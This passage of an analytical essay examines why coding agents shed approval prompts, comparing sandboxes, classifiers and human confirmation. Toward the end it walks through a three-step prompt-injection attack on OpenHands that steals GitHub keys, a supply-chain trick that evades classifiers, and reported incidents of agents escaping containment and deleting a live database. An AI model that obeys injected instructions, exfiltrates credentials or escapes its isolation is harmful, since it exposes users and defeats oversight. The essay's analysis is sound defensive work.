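Not every capable agent acquires a bypass mode, though. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computing jobs. Agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home folder, since such a write could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a job always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. The developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot", their term for acting without confirmation. This case is evidence that a full bypass mode is not inevitable, but because users can still turn off some prompts, it is only weak evidence against the milder claim that people will want fewer of them. However, 22.4% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents refuse blanket permission and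 prefer to be asked each time.

It is less clear whether people use bypass mode more as models become more capable. More experienced Claude Code users skip approvals more often, but this doesn't show that better models have the same effect. User experience, model capability and general exposure to agents have all risen since 2023. Anthropic could isolate the effect of capability by comparing how often the same users skip approvals in the weeks before and after it releases a better model, since their habits and exposure would hardly change in that time. Auto-GPT does not fit the prediction that use rises with capability well, because it had continuous mode within a week of its release, when its models were too weak to make good use of it. Its developers evidently expected people to want an agent that runs alone even before the models were good enough.

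Learning predicts that defaults tighten after trouble. The changes described so far give a mixed answer:

| Change | Direction | Trouble or reason behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT 0.4.3, 2023 | Stricter: closed two holes in its isolation | Two security flaws |
| AutoGen 0.2.8, January 2024 | Stricter: code runs in Docker by default | New users could overlook the risk; no incident cited |
| Replit, July 2025 | Stricter: separates test and live databases | An agent deleted a customer's live database |
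| OpenClaw 2026.4.2, April 2026 | Looser: no approval prompts by default | No reason given; followed a widely reported accident |
| OpenClaw's sandbox, spring 2026 | Stricter: checks the sandbox's settings, but the sandbox stays optional | Security advisories |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Mixed: a classifier replaces the user's approval | Data on how users treat prompts |

Replit best fits the explanation that developers learn from accidents. AutoGen moved in the expected direction, but its maintainers acted on a foreseeable risk and cited no accident. OpenClaw fits badly. Its maintainers removed the default prompts little more than a month after Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, while researchers were filing hundreds of advisories. One might have expected them to require approval more often instead.

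In several of these cases, developers fixed the particular flaw but kept the riskier option available, or even as the default. OpenClaw improved its sandbox but left it off by default. Developers learned something from these flaws, as NASA's engineers did from the O-rings. The engineers investigated and fixed the damage after each flight, and the fixes made it easier to keep flying with a design they knew was flawed. Vaughan told Davies that such engineers "really learn by doing". A long list of security patches is therefore not enough to show that a project has escaped normalization. That depends on whether the developers ever use what they find to reconsider the default.

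Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalizing risk. An organisation that is learning should revise its policies in response to new safety information, while one that is normalizing risk should revise them in response to competitors. They were writing about AI companies' safety policies, but the test would also suit default settings, which have version numbers and release dates. Researchers would need a record of every change to the approval and isolation defaults in a fixed set of agents, and a timeline of incidents and rival products. The six changes in the table are too few for this, and the reason for the most important one isn't in OpenClaw's release notes. Claude Code's change would also be hard to classify, since Anthropic had both new safety data and a commercial reason to let customers leave the agent unattended.

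### How an option spreads

All three explanations can be partly true because they can apply at different stages. A developer may add a bypass option because users want to step away while the agent works. Users who try it without harm become less cautious, and some recommend it to others. After an accident, the developer blocks one kind of command but keeps the option. In this sequence, convenience explains why the option exists, normalization explains why people keep using it, and learning explains why its worst consequences become rarer.

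An option can also spread without being anyone's default. Willison built his talk around two opposite pieces of advice, that people should always use Claude Code's bypass flag and that they should never use it. The audience cheered only the first. These users already knew and liked the flag, and they can't have learned that from the default, because Anthropic had left the flag off.

The shared term "YOLO mode" makes this easier. Willison uses it for Claude Code's flag and for the equivalent in Codex, so someone who has heard of it in one product knows to look for it in the other. By April 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers were using "YOLO" in their release notes to describe a default setting. A joke about recklessness had become the ordinary name for a product's normal behaviour, which is perhaps the nearest thing in the record to normalization in the everyday sense.

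The 2023 projects may have contributed to this, although their term "continuous mode" did not catch on. Auto-GPT's publicity showed a large audience that an agent could run without asking for approval. That may have made demand for this appear sooner, though it would have appeared anyway once models could work alone for an hour. Such an effect on timing would be hard to detect because it would not be visible in the settings of 2026.

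### Whether fewer prompts mean less safety

The convenience and normalization explanations usually describe a decline in which people gave up a safeguard. The counterargument is that the safeguard was weak. Even Willison, who opposes lax security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps "is clearly not going to result in safe behavior".

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, applies Vaughan's idea to the human approvers. *Amazon Hates the Human Loop. They Might Be Right* (Herm-an, 2026), a blog post about an interview Brandwine gave to The Register, relays his comparison with a hospital emergency room. A new member of staff reacts to every alarm, but after a month of false alarms ignores them all, including the real one. On this view the approval prompt is itself a normalized risk, because everyone involved treats it as a check that nobody performs.

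In Anthropic's tester study, people let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the auto mode classifier let through 11. If those rates held in ordinary use, what replaced the prompts would matter far more than whether they were removed. Turning off prompts without replacing them would increase the number of dangerous commands that run by about 16%, from 86 to 100, while switching from prompts to the classifier would reduce it by 87%, from 86 to 11.

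The rates probably don't hold exactly, and a careful reviewer loses more by giving up prompts than an average tester does. The calculation also leaves out that people who no longer have to answer prompts give agents more work, as Willison did with his side quests, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. On the testers' figures, someone who switched to the classifier would have to let agents attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before the gain disappeared. Someone who removed the prompts and put nothing in their place has no such gain, so every extra task adds to the risk.

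Besides stopping commands, prompts show the user what the agent is doing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found individual permission messages easy to understand but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. A classifier that blocks the right commands doesn't restore that knowledge, but a readable log might, and 57.9% of the survey's respondents wanted one.

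Willison's preferred replacement is isolation, and an attack that Rehberger demonstrated on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, shows which kind. It works in three steps:

1. The agent opens a web page containing a message that asks for help with "debugging".
2. It treats the message as a request from its user and searches its environment variables for GitHub keys.
3. It puts what it finds into a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address. The attacker reads the key from the server's records.

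A sandbox that only restricts files would not help, because the keys are already inside it. Auto-GPT's container install had the same weakness. A sandbox that restricts network connections would stop the third step, since the agent could not reach the attacker's server. Willison says controlling file access is easy but controlling network access is "really hard", because agents have good reasons to download things. He thinks the best sandbox runs on somebody else's computer, where an attacker can't reach the user's own files, though the code the agent is working on can still leak.

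He is less willing to rely on a classifier. In October 2025 he argued that using more AI to detect prompt injection was no defence unless it worked every time. By August 2026 he had softened, after two members of the Claude Code team told him that almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode. But he still doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package comes with instructions to fetch some model files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. Fetching files before tests is normal, so the command looks routine to a classifier and would look just as routine to a person reading a prompt.

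Isolation can fail too. Barkett and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised another company's live systems. The agents combined several exploits to get out, which a faulty clean-up script would not do by accident. A sandbox is still good protection against ordinary mistakes, but it is less reliable against a very capable agent.

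The harder objection to the optimistic reply is that it assumes something replaces the prompts, when many users remove them and add nothing. OpenClaw ships without prompts and with its sandbox off. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, which one interviewee described as crossing one's fingers and hoping. More encouragingly, 82.2% were readier to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 50.5% set limits before the agent starts. These groups may overlap considerably. A developer who lets an agent write tests unwatched inside a container belongs to all three and is taking little risk.

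The share of sessions that run with no permission prompts, no classifier and no isolation would settle much of this dispute, but Anthropic's usage figures do not include it.
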